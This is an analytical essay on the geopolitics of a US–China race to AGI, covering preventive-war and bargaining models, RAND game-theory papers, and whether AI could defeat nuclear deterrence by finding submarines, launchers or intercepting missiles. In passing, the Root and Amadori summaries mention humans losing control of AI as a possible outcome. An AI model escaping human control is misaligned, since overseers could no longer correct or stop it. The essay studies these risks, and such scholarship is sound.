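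American officials and companies therefore take a risk when they say that whoever builds AGI first will dominate the world. If Chinese leaders believe this, their estimate of s rises, whether or not the claim is true. Rendall and colleagues judge that China does not yet appear bent on a race to superintelligence, which suggests that its leaders have not been persuaded so far.

### Weapons that may or may not arrive

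*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models this kind of doubt more fully. Two states bargain repeatedly, and in each period either may obtain a new weapon by chance. If only one state has the weapon, it may attack to keep its monopoly. It does so only if the advantage it would lose is greater than the combined costs of war to both sides and, however large that advantage, only if the other state seems likely enough to get the weapon soon.

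In this case the stronger state attacks. Bas and Coe give the example of the Musket Wars in early nineteenth-century New Zealand, when Maori tribes that had bought guns from European traders attacked tribes that had none. Bas and Coe argue that the attackers wanted to stop the other tribes from getting guns too. By the same reasoning, a United States that reached AGI first could have a motive to attack China, although most discussion of AI and war is about China attacking the leader.

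When the rival's programme becomes more likely to succeed over time, the worried state has a reason to watch and wait. A later war would do the same damage, and the programme may fail in the meantime. The risk of waiting is that the rival gets lucky and finishes early.

Bas and Coe think this is part of why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before the Soviets had the bomb. In June 1946 President Truman wrote in a private note, "Get plenty of Atomic Bombs on hand—drop one on Stalin". Truman never acted on it, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, years earlier than American officials had expected. Some historians put more weight on moral objections or on how unready American forces were for another war, and a model can't show which explanation is right.

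If governments treat AGI the same way, years of peace during the race would be weak evidence of safety, because the incentive to attack is greatest just before the rival succeeds. Governments would also find it hard to recognise that moment, because an AI company can test a model internally for months, whereas the Soviet Union had to explode a bomb to test it.

Secrecy can protect a state developing a weapon. A rival that could see all of the state's progress would wait until the weapon was about to arrive and then attack. A rival that sees nothing knows only that the weapon could arrive at some point over many years, so the chance of it arriving in any one year may never be high enough to justify a war. Inspections, which many proposals for AI treaties include, would calm the rival if they revealed slow progress but could alarm it if they revealed fast progress.

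The AGI race is at an earlier stage, in which neither side has the new technology. The expected shift in power then depends on how lopsided the race is. Suppose the United States has a 30% chance of reaching AGI in the next period and China has a 10% chance, and that having AGI alone raises a country's chance of victory by 50 percentage points. The United States would end up alone with AGI 27% of the time and China 7%, so China should expect its chance of victory to fall by 10 points on average.

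If each country had a 30% chance of getting AGI, there would be a 42% chance that only one of them got it, but neither would lose power on average. In Bas and Coe's model, neither country attacks at this stage as long as the balance of power returns to its earlier level after both have AGI. Helping China keep up would therefore make an early attack less likely, although most American policy aims to widen the lead. But a close race only postpones the risk, because one country may still get AGI first and then want to stop the other from getting it.

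A state that expects a war later also has a reason to fight now. This reason did not arise in earlier models because all future shifts in power favoured the same state, so that state had no reason to start a war. Bas and Coe apply this reasoning to the Six-Day War of 1967, arguing that Israel's nuclear programme was part of the war's origins. They acknowledge that the historical work they rely on is controversial.

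### Hidden programmes

In Bas and Coe's model, neither state can stop a weapon from spreading except by war. In *Known Unknowns*, Debs and Monteiro (2014) let the weaker state choose whether to build it, because most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investment. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro adds that economic growth alone rarely causes such a shift. AI could be an exception if it makes one country's economy grow many times faster than the rest.

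If everyone can see a state's decision to build, there is no war, because the state knows that starting a programme would bring an attack and so doesn't start one.

War becomes possible when a state can hide its weapons programme until the weapon is finished. If its rival never attacked on suspicion, the state would always build. But if the state always built, the rival would always attack, and the state would then be better off not building. In the only stable outcome, neither side can predict what the other will do. The state sometimes builds in secret, and the rival sometimes attacks without proof, so the rival will sometimes attack a country that has no programme. Debs and Monteiro apply this to the Iraq War of 2003, when the United States invaded a country whose suspected nuclear programme had ended years earlier.

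The two models therefore have opposite implications for openness. In Debs and Monteiro's model, openness prevents war because a state does not start arming if its rival can see it. In Bas and Coe's model, the state keeps arming anyway, and openness lets its rival work out when to strike.

Bas and Coe's assumption seems closer to the truth for American AI. Private companies build frontier models to make money, and Washington would find it hard to stop them even if it took a Chinese threat seriously. Such a threat is also much less believable than an American threat against Iraq, since the United States could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Debs and Monteiro's model fits a smaller country better. If the United States would not tolerate a frontier AI project in a hostile state without nuclear weapons, that state might not start one, or might hide it and risk an attack based on a false alarm.

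### RAND's models of the AGI race

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) models the AGI race more directly, as a game between two identical countries, such as the United States and China. Each chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that neglects safety, without knowing what the other has chosen. In the game, exactly one of them gets AGI.

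The country that gets AGI first receives a benefit, A, and the other receives a smaller benefit, B. If both choose the same pace, each has a 50% chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. Whenever at least one country accelerates, both lose c, which represents the added danger of accidents, misuse and conflict between great powers.

Racing is the best choice whatever the other country does if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c. The left side is the extra chance of coming first, multiplied by how much better it is to be first than second. Suppose A is 10, B is 2 and x is 25%. Accelerating alone then brings an extra 0.25 × 8 = 2. The payoffs depend on the cost of the danger:

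| What the countries choose | Payoffs if c = 1 | Payoffs if c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 6 each | 6 each |
| Only one accelerates | 7 for the faster, 3 for the slower | 5 for the faster, 1 for the slower |
| Both accelerate | 5 each | 3 each |

With c = 1, this is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country gains by accelerating whether or not the other does, so both accelerate and get 5, although both would get 6 if neither accelerated.

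With c = 3, a country that trusts its rival to hold back does better by holding back too. But racing remains an equilibrium, because a country that expects its rival to accelerate gets 3 by following and only 1 by holding back. Holding back is the better choice only if a country is more than two-thirds sure that its rival will do the same. So even if American and Chinese leaders agree that racing is dangerous, each has to be able to check what the other is doing, which is why Abraham and colleagues emphasize verification so strongly.

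In a second version, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. Restraint is easier to maintain when AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round, because the steady income then matters more than the final prize. If c = 1, each country sticks to one pace throughout, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country will hold back only if holding back earns it at least 0.11 more per round than accelerating alone. At a 50% chance, it must earn at least 1 more.

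An agreement to slow down would be easier to keep while AGI still seems far away, if holding back earns a country more than racing does. That is doubtful, since AI companies with better models usually attract more customers. Restraint can also last if each country threatens to race permanently once the other cheats. This works when AGI is far off and both countries earn more if both hold back than if both race, which is plausible if racing mostly means spending more to stay level with each other.

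Neither country can attack in this game, but *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also written for RAND, includes sabotage. The economies of the United States and China would grow most if the two countries cooperated, but sabotage is the better choice for each, so they sabotage each other. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated play and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when the model includes shared dangers that build up over time, such as misuse of AI, loss of control over it or its spread to others. The two countries might then work together to keep others from getting dangerous AI.

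Repeated play makes rivalry worse in Root's model but can help sustain restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. The results differ because the models make different assumptions, so neither result applies to AI races in general. Root's model also predicts mutual sabotage, but there is no public case of the United States or China sabotaging the other's frontier AI projects. Either the sabotage is secret, or the two governments see its advantages and disadvantages differently from the players in Root's model.

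### Where the numbers come from

Nobody has measured any of the quantities in these models, so a model can show that war follows if s exceeds 0.6 without establishing whether s is 0.1 or 0.9. There are no past cases of AGI from which to estimate how far it would shift the military balance, and there is only indirect evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks the odds are.

Small changes in the set-up can also matter as much as the numbers. In the worked example, the rising state made the offers and left the declining state with 0.1 tomorrow. If the declining state makes tomorrow's offer instead, it only has to match what the rising state would get from war, 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and can keep 0.3. Peace is then worth 1.3 to the declining state, exactly as much as war. No theory predicts which state would make the offer.

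The example also assumed that a war today would permanently prevent the shift in power. An attack on data centres might only delay an AI programme. If the attack had an even chance of preventing the shift, fighting would be worth 1.0 and peace 1.1, so the declining state would choose peace. It should attack only if the chance of success is better than two in three, which would be hard to achieve because the programme's researchers and code would probably survive.

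Governments also contain factions with their own interests, and Powell shows that a ruling faction may choose a war that is bad for the country if winning would help it stay in power. The RAND models leave out third countries, although Taiwan, Japan and South Korea would probably be involved in any war between the United States and China. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that real countries may have unequal stakes or disagree about the risks, and that AGI may never arrive.

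Even with perfect inputs, these models might not be able to predict a particular war. Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient. States with private information or a commitment problem often reach a deal anyway, and Gartzke compares explaining a particular failure to do so with explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

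## Whether AI could cancel nuclear deterrence

A state that can still destroy an attacker's cities is very hard to conquer, whoever leads in AI. So how much AI could shift the balance between great powers depends mainly on whether it can threaten their second-strike capability.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in arguing that nuclear weapons changed war because a state can use them to destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. His example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population and a minuscule economy. Before 1945, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless another one protected it, but now its nuclear weapons make an invasion far too dangerous.

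An economic boom driven by AI would not remove this threat, as Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, pointed out in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours. The American and South Korean economies are together about a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the two countries can rarely make it do anything it strongly opposes.

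Goldstein and Salib (2025) conclude in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that deterrence matters more than who wins the AI race. They argue that the winner will not rule the world if nuclear arsenals remain safe, but that every nuclear power will take dangerous steps to protect its own arsenal if they do not.

### The claim that a lead in AI would be decisive

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence would probably let a country destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they could be used. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and fit a century of military progress into less than a decade. The lead could then be as decisive as the American lead over Iraq in 1991, when the coalition lost 292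 soldiers and Iraq lost at least 20,000.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the paper that proposed MAIM, is more cautious. It distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", in which a state can subdue others but not disarm them, from a "strategic monopoly", in which its rivals can no longer retaliate. It lists ways AI might produce a monopoly, including finding submarines and mobile launchers and stopping missiles in flight, but does not argue in detail that any of them would work.

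An attacker would have to destroy almost everything at once, since a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads. Suppose a country has 10 missile submarines and 100 mobile launchers, and the attacker has the same independent chance of destroying each one:

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 10 submarines | Chance of destroying all 110 targets |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.4% |
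| 99% | 90% | 33% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

In practice, the attacker's chances of success against different targets would not be independent. A method that works on one submarine may work on all of them, and a decoy that fools the attacker's AI once may do so wherever it is used.

### Finding submarines

Modern submarines are hard to find because the ocean is vast, seawater blocks radar, and noise from ships and waves masks the faint sounds they make. In February 2009 a British and a French missile submarine collided in the Atlantic, apparently because neither had detected the other.

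AI might help find submarines by combining weak signals from many sensors. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, expects that satellites will find submarines and that underwater drones will follow them. A 2025 article from City St George's, University of London, suggested that the oceans may become largely transparent by the 2030s.

Specialists who have studied new ways of detecting submarines are mostly sceptical of them. Sanchez, in *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, examined quantum sensors, satellites, new acoustic methods and AI, and found that only AI analysis of sonar recordings offered a real improvement, and a modest one. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, points out that the same sensors and drones can protect submarines, and expects protection to improve faster than the threat. Submarines can also use decoys that play recorded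 engine noise, or stay near home, where their own navy can keep hunters away. China is developing an undersea surveillance programme called Transparent Oceans, but Horowitz (2026), a political scientist and former Pentagon official, told a US congressional commission that China cannot yet challenge American submarines.

Stefanick expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least twenty years. AI could shorten that period by speeding up research. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing research ten times faster. Twenty years of progress would then take two, while the newest American missile submarines should serve for several decades. Faster research would also help navies hide their submarines, so it matters most if one country has it and its rivals do not.

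The United States has held a temporary advantage before. From the 1960s to the 1980s, its navy could often track Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt, but Winter-Levy says the Americans never came close to being able to destroy the whole submarine fleet.

### Finding mobile launchers

Russia and China also carry nuclear missiles on large trucks that move between hiding places. AI is better suited to finding these trucks than to finding submarines. American satellites already collect more images than analysts can examine, and China parades its launchers through Beijing, so there are plenty of training images. Winter-Levy says this kind of search is in many ways a proven use of AI. An attacker would not need a launcher's exact position, because it could hit a small search area with nuclear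 warheads.

Many of the countermeasures are cheap. A country can hang netting over roads, build dummy launchers, use tunnels, or move its trucks at night and under cloud. In the 1991 Gulf War, Aschenbrenner's own example, coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and an official American study later found no firm proof that they had destroyed any. Sensors have improved greatly since then, but a trained crew with good decoys could still make an attacker doubt that it had found every launcher.

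### Stopping missiles in flight

A missile fired from Russia or China would travel at around twenty times the speed of sound and reach the United States in about half an hour. Aschenbrenner expects that AI will improve sensors and that robot factories will build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile. He cites Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 as a sign of what is possible. Israel and its allies stopped nearly all of about 300 drones and missiles, but many of those were slow drones. When Iran fired around 200 ballistic missiles in October 2024, satellite images showed some thirty impacts at one Israeli air base.

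Pimpale makes a more careful case, based on cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender will lose any competition to build more. The defender would win if AI cut the price of an interceptor a hundredfold, to $100,000, but Pimpale forecasts only a tenfold cut. That would bring the interceptor down to the price of the missile, and the other side could still add cheap decoys.

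Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 31–51% of their money on production and the rest on research and administration. If AI made research and administration free, total costs would fall by a half to two thirds. For a tenfold cut, production would also have to become 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale thinks parts can get much cheaper, because much of their price covers design and testing. A $100,000 device that measures which way a satellite is pointing may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components.

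Present defences are far from cancelling nuclear deterrence. Winter-Levy says that the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over twenty years and might stop a North Korean attack, but not a Russian one. Russia's nuclear-armed underwater drone could also bypass it. Fearon adds that a desperate state could smuggle small nuclear devices into an enemy's cities, as traffickers smuggle drugs.

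### Disrupting nuclear command

An attacker could also try to stop an enemy's leaders from ordering retaliation. AI could most plausibly help through cyberattacks, but this route is also the hardest to assess from public sources because governments keep their weaknesses and defences secret.

Nuclear command systems have many backups. The American one consists of more than 150 separate systems, and some countries have command bunkers about 700 metres underground. Britain's submarines carry sealed letters from the prime minister with orders for the captain if Britain has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built Dead Hand to launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead. Hackers may therefore delay retaliation without preventing it, though a delay would help an attacker who was also hunting submarines and launchers.

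Fearon proposes protecting command systems from AI hackers by disconnecting them from outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, agrees that AI would have no reliable way across such an air gap. This is too confident, since Stuxnet got into an Iranian plant that had no internet connection, probably on a USB stick. But even an attacker with access to a nuclear command system would not know whether its malware would work when needed. It could not test the malware on the real system, because the other side might mistake the test for the start of a war.

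### Fearon's argument step by step

Fearon writes that to cancel deterrence, AI would have to make possible either a strike that destroys nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a defence that stops nearly all of them. He argues that several limits apply to any intelligence, however great.

Physics is the most obvious limit on what AI can do, since no AI will send a signal faster than light. Randomness is another limit. If a general chooses between plans by tossing a coin in a closed room, an AI cannot predict the choice because it has no information about the toss. Submarine captains and missile truck crews could choose their routes the same way.

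A disarming strike would also require thousands of sensors, missiles and people to work as planned within minutes, and small unseen events could change the result. Nobody could rehearse it. Engineers can improve an air traffic system by watching it operate every day, but a disarming strike would happen only once, against an enemy trying to disrupt it. An AI could simulate the strike, but the simulations would rest on assumptions that nobody could check.

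Fearon adds that even after a brilliant weapon is designed, factories have to build it and armed forces have to learn to use it, which gives rivals time to respond. Even if all the rivals' missiles became useless, they would have other ways to deliver a nuclear bomb. He concludes that AI is unlikely to give anyone high confidence that a disarming strike would succeed, though he does not claim that one would certainly fail.

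The argument about testing is the strongest because it holds however capable the AI is. But it applies less to tracking submarines than to the strike itself. A navy that followed every enemy submarine for a year, and confirmed each position when the boats came home, would have good evidence that its tracking system worked.

Edward Geist, a RAND researcher whose book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) Fearon relies on, goes further and argues from theoretical computer science that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to track targets for a disarming strike. The computer would have to work out which detections belong to the same object. If three sensors each pick up the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match the detections, and every decoy adds more. For three or more sensors, computer scientists know of no method that always finds the best match quickly.

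This does not settle the question, because computers often find good approximate answers to such problems, and air-defence systems match radar tracks every day. But a disarming strike leaves little room for approximation. Winter-Levy accepts that the problem is very hard but does not go as far as Geist. Geist also expects AI to improve deception, giving the defender better decoys.

### Replies to Fearon

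Rendall and colleagues doubt that people can know what a superintelligence could do. They suggest that humans speculating about whether it could disarm a nuclear power might be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them. Fearon compares this kind of reasoning to Calvinball, a comic-strip game in which the players make up the rules, because if an AI can do anything, no policy can protect against it. His objection is fair, but it does not make an unforeseen method unlikely.

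A better answer is that the attacker's leaders would be just as ignorant. Lalwani asks whether a president would trust an AI system's list of where all of China's nuclear weapons were. If no human could understand how the system had found them, the president would have to risk American cities on the list being right. A leader might take that risk if the system had been right about everything else for years.

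Rapid AI progress is a more serious problem for Fearon's argument, since most countermeasures take time. Other countries would notice and could respond if the United States filled the oceans with sensors or put thousands of interceptors into orbit, but they might not notice if it became much better at analysing satellite images it already had. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that very rapid progress could therefore create a dangerous period before other states adapted.

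A first strike may also tempt a government even if it cannot destroy the enemy's whole arsenal. Most academics think it makes little difference whether 10% or 30% of that arsenal survives, because losing several cities would be unacceptable. American policy, however, has long treated the difference between losing two cities and losing twenty as worth planning for. By that standard, AI could weaken deterrence well before it made a perfect strike possible.

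Fear of a disarming strike can cause harm even if the strike would fail. A government that doubts its arsenal would survive may let junior officers launch missiles or build new dead-hand systems. Goldstein and Salib warn that such steps would make an accidental or unauthorised launch much more likely. Horowitz argues that states with less confidence in their second strike are more likely to use AI in ways that let a crisis escalate at machine speed. Rendall and colleagues expect such states to be quicker to fire in a crisis. Fearon accepts much of this, and regards mutual fear during a crisis as a greater danger than a planned attack.

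### What follows for different states

Russia's nuclear deterrent looks fairly safe. Russia has thousands of warheads, as well as submarines and mobile launchers. It can build decoys and keep its submarines close to its northern coast without a frontier AI model.

China has more reason to worry. To reach the open Pacific, its submarines have to pass through straits between islands that American allies and partners control, much as Soviet submarines had to pass Iceland. Many of its missiles are on trucks. But if it launched its 600 or so warheads against a defence that stopped 99% of them, there would still be a 99.8% chance that at least one got through.

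China's nuclear arsenal is much more useful for protecting its territory than for achieving ambitions such as control of Taiwan. Fearon compares a nuclear crisis to an auction in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can beat the stronger one. The United States cares less about Taiwan than about its own cities, and China may care about Taiwan more than the United States does. Better AI could still decide a conventional battle over Taiwan. Fearon thinks it could help China disable American forces early in an attack, but he expects AI to favour defenders overall because attackers have to move in the open.

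Small arsenals are more vulnerable. North Korea has about 50 warheads, and against the same 99% defence there would be a 60% chance that none got through. An American president who thought war was coming anyway might then be tempted to strike first. Britain keeps its nuclear weapons only on submarines, usually with one at sea, so a rival that could follow one boat would threaten the whole deterrent. According to CSIS's *The Future of Submarine Second Strike and the Balance of Stability*, India, Pakistan and North Korea have begun developing nuclear forces at sea. These would make their arsenals less vulnerable only if the submarines were quiet enough to avoid detection.

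A country that leads in AI would not need to defeat a nuclear deterrent to attack states that have no nuclear weapons. Goldstein and Salib expect such a country to win more proxy wars, and perhaps to start more of them. It could also threaten another country's power grid or banks with cyberattacks. The United States has promised to defend Japan and South Korea, but a country without a nuclear-armed ally would have to rely on its own forces.

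Weisiger thinks the advantage would be smaller than it sounds against a well-prepared army. In Ukraine each side has answered new drones with jamming and nets, and an AI-equipped force would lose equipment quickly and have to keep replacing it. Conquest also doesn't guarantee control, as the United States found in Afghanistan and Iraq. But a poorly equipped army could lose as quickly as Iraq's did in 2003, even if the occupation that followed failed.

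If nuclear weapons remain the most reliable protection against a far stronger power, AI gives states without them another reason to want them. Fearon thinks AGI might also make them easier to acquire. But a state that starts a nuclear programme has no deterrent until it finishes, and a rival may attack before then, as Israel did at Osirak.

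## Expert assessments of an attack on a rival's AI programme

As long as nuclear deterrence holds, a state that attacked another great power's AI programme would risk its own cities to prevent a loss that might never come. Most experts who have studied such an attack think it is unlikely, but they disagree about how unlikely and about which country would be most tempted to attack.

### Why the leader may be the likelier attacker

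In the RAND working paper *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) assumed that rapid progress towards AGI would continue and asked how political leaders would respond. They made no forecast about the technology. RAND's later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, takes the same approach.

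Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables that the RAND researchers use: the expected shift in power, how well the available ways of stopping it would work, how much they would cost, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. That conflict could be a war, or extortionate demands once the rival is stronger.

Most countries that fall behind in AI would never consider an attack, because they do not see conflict with the leader as inevitable. France is further behind the United States than China is, but French leaders do not expect an American invasion. The decision also depends on what a government would lose by bombing a rival and how well it would work, compared with other ways to slow the rival down. The United States already tries to slow Chinese AI with export controls, which have reduced some chip sales but caused no deaths. A government has less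 reason to start a war when a less damaging method partly works.

RAND finds that the risk of attack is higher when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and higher still if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's lead to last. If AI spreads slowly through economies and armies, leaders will think they have time to catch up. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concludes that the risk depends largely on whether leaders believe in powerful AI. Explaining the technology to them may therefore make an attack more likely.

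Burdette and Demelash worked through three scenarios and concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one.

Most public discussion assumes that China would attack an American project that is about to succeed, rather than the United States attacking a Chinese one. But China would be acting on a forecast, risking war over a technology that might never arrive or might disappoint. Once the United States had AGI, American leaders would know what it could do and how much they would lose if China got it too. With China seven months behind, they would also know roughly how long they had before it caught up.

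The country leading in AI would probably also find an attack easier. If AGI had improved its cyberattacks and air defences, a strike would be more likely to succeed and retaliation would do less damage. China, by contrast, would have to attack a country that was already stronger. In Bas and Coe's model, where weapons spread by chance, the attacker is also the state with a monopoly on them.

Both risks in this comparison are small, however. For example, if the chance of an attack to prevent a monopoly were 1% and the chance of an attack to keep one were 3%, the leader would be three times as likely to attack, but peace would still be by far the most likely outcome. A state with AGI could also use it to get further ahead, which would be safer than attacking. And China's nuclear weapons would still deter the United States, unless AGI could find them.

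RAND's working paper compares the likelihood of preventive *war* in the two cases, while the later version compares the likelihood of preventive *attacks*. This small change matters because a leading state that wanted to keep its monopoly could start with sabotage, which may never become a war. Another RAND paper, whose abstract appears in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, treats the two cases as separate problems, examining how leaders would respond if a rival seemed about to win the race and how they would respond if their own country had won and then faced a challenger.

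### The argument that a race invites attack

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) rate the danger much higher, at least if the assumptions behind an American race to superintelligence are right. Supporters of the race assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. Katzke and Futerman don't defend either assumption, but they argue that anyone who accepts both must also accept that China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their existence and might attack it.

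A full nuclear attack would be suicidal, so Katzke and Futerman expect something smaller. China might use cyberattacks, conventional weapons or even a few tactical nuclear weapons against data centres and chip factories, hoping that the United States would also limit its response. They point out that non-nuclear options may make an attack more likely, because the attacker can convince itself that it will not provoke nuclear retaliation. They call such an attack pre-emptive, though it would really be preventive.

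They think a country can race without much risk of attack only if its rivals do not realise what superintelligence would mean, if it can keep the project secret, or if its rivals think they can win the race themselves.

The exception for rivals that do not realise the stakes may protect the United States now, because Chinese leaders do not seem to believe that superintelligence will decide everything. American companies could persuade them otherwise. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called for democracies to use AI to gain "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991". A project that needs huge buildings would be hard to keep secret, since Cottier and Bye could estimate the size of Horinger from pictures of its cooling units, but a secret improvement in algorithms would be much harder to spot.

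China's belief that it can win depends on how its leaders interpret the gap of about seven months between American and Chinese AI. If they come to share 祁's suspicion that American AI is pulling ahead because it now helps build its successors, this exception will no longer apply.

Katzke and Futerman's argument is weakest in assuming that the war would stay limited. If superintelligence is valuable enough for China to risk war to stop it, the United States also has reason to risk war to keep it. An American president who had just lost such an important lead would have little reason to show restraint, and a rational Chinese government would know this before it attacked. Their premises therefore strengthen China's motive to attack but also make an attack more dangerous for China.

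*Modeling the Geopolitics of AI Development* (Amadori and colleagues, 2025) describes three possible outcomes if AI can give one state overwhelming power and no international agreement prevents its development. One superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is falling behind attacks its rival before it is too late, or humans lose control of the AI. Middle powers can't win the race or stop it on their own, so their safety depends on what the superpowers do. The paper explains clearly how a war could start, but its outcomes depend on the assumptions that AI progress will be very fast and diplomacy will fail.

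Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, restates the forecast by Hendrycks and colleagues that countries will attack rival superintelligence projects as three claims that lead to two conclusions. This is sensible, because a government that fears a rival's project will attack only if it also thinks that a strike would work and that it could survive the response. The forecast covers strikes on energy infrastructure as well as on computing power. A gigawatt data centre cannot run without its substations and gas turbines, and large transformers can take years to replace.

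### The qualified view and Taiwan

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take a position between RAND's and that of Katzke and Futerman. They doubt that either superpower would attack, partly because politicians with no experience of superintelligence are likely to dismiss it as science fiction. They add that cyberattacks might not be enough to stop a rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war to stop another from doing something that looks harmless.

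A government that attacked a rival's AI data centre would struggle to justify it to other countries. In October 1962 the United States could show the world photographs of Soviet missile sites in Cuba. If China bombed a data centre in Texas, it would have to explain that a building also used for ordinary commercial work, such as answering customer emails, was about to produce something that would make China defenceless. Few other governments would believe this, and some that might have stayed neutral would side with the United States.

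But Rendall and colleagues also use the Cuban missile crisis to show the limits of this reassurance. The United States risked nuclear war then, and a superpower might do so again if the alternative was a rival with a decisive strategic advantage. They think this would be most likely if the rival's best AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion, in which each generation of AI quickly builds a better one. Leaders would then lose their main reason for complacency, which is that an intelligence explosion is only a theory.

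They also describe how an AI race could lead to war over Taiwan, even if nobody bombs a data centre. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from the island, which China claims as its territory and the United States might defend. The race would make both sides care more about Taiwan, so a crisis there would be more likely to turn into a war.

Losing the supply of chips from Taiwan could hurt the United States more than losing data centres. Suppose American computing power doubles every nine months. If an enemy destroyed half of it today, but new chips kept arriving and there was somewhere to install them, the United States would return to its present level in about five months. After a year, it would have about 80% of the computing power it would otherwise have had. If the enemy instead stopped all new deliveries without destroying anything, the figure after a year would be about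 40%.

A blockade of Taiwan would not stop every chip delivery, because TSMC also makes chips in Arizona and companies hold some in reserve. China would suffer badly too, since it is even more exposed to a loss of chips. But a blockade would have another attraction for a Chinese leader who wanted to slow American AI, because China could cite its older dispute over Taiwan without mentioning AI. Historians might never know how much AI had contributed to the decision. A blockade seems a more plausible path from AI to war than a missile attack on Texas.

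### Kreps and Brundage on speed

Two contributors to the RAND collection edited by Mitre, Horowitz and others take opposite views on whether a fast or slow AI race would be safer. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, thinks the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when governments know that something important is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got. The longer this period lasts, the more chances they have to misjudge each other. Private companies add to this risk, because their schedules may not match their government's policy and a company's mistake could look like an official decision.

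Kreps therefore argues for moving quickly, provided governments can see enough of each other's progress. Published test results, the size of training runs and data centres' electricity use might be enough, and she does not ask for full openness. She also expects AGI to help in a crisis by simulating how a blockade or sanctions would play out. If American and Chinese systems gave similar forecasts, leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

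Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, thinks the problem is the speed of AI development. He argues that companies already neglect safety to beat their competitors, and that the consequences will get worse as armies and spy agencies adopt their products. He also expects AI to make cyberattacks easier to carry out and biological weapons easier to produce. According to the collection's editors, he fears that a state will believe a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent and feel that it must strike first.

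They disagree partly about dates. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027, computers will do nearly every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period that Kreps fears is nearly over, and there is little to gain by hurrying through it.

They also worry about different causes of war. Kreps focuses on private information, which can lead two states to disagree about who would win. Faster and more visible progress might reduce that problem, but it would make the commitment problem worse, because a sudden shift in power is harder to compensate for than a slow one. Kreps's proposal makes sense if governments are more likely to fight because they misjudge who would win than because they fear losing power later.

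Her main historical example, the period from 1945 to 1962, does not support her argument well. American and Soviet uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba in those years, but all of these crises came after the United States had built the bomb, and most came after the Soviet Union had too. The bomb did not end the uncertainty, because each side still had to guess how many weapons the other had and when it would use them. AGI could easily start a similar period, since nobody will be able to count its military uses by satellite.

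Kreps acknowledges that one state might hide its work while the other was open, and that shared AI forecasts could contain shared errors. But her plan requires both speed and openness, and racing makes secrecy more likely because a state that thinks it is winning has good reasons to hide its methods.

### The CNAS proposal to plan for strikes on China

In August 2026 the idea of an American attack moved from academic papers into advice to the US government. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, wrote *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank where he now works. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting when it will arrive, and considers how the United States and China would compete at each stage.

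Stokes divides the future into four phases. In the first, both countries are pursuing AGI; in the second, one is on the verge of it; in the third, only one has it; and in the fourth, both do. Of RAND's two motives for an attack, preventing a rival's monopoly applies in the second phase, and keeping one's own monopoly applies in the third. Stokes warns that the phases may run together because AGI may not arrive at a clear or visible moment. That would make a strike harder to plan, because officials need a trigger they can recognise.

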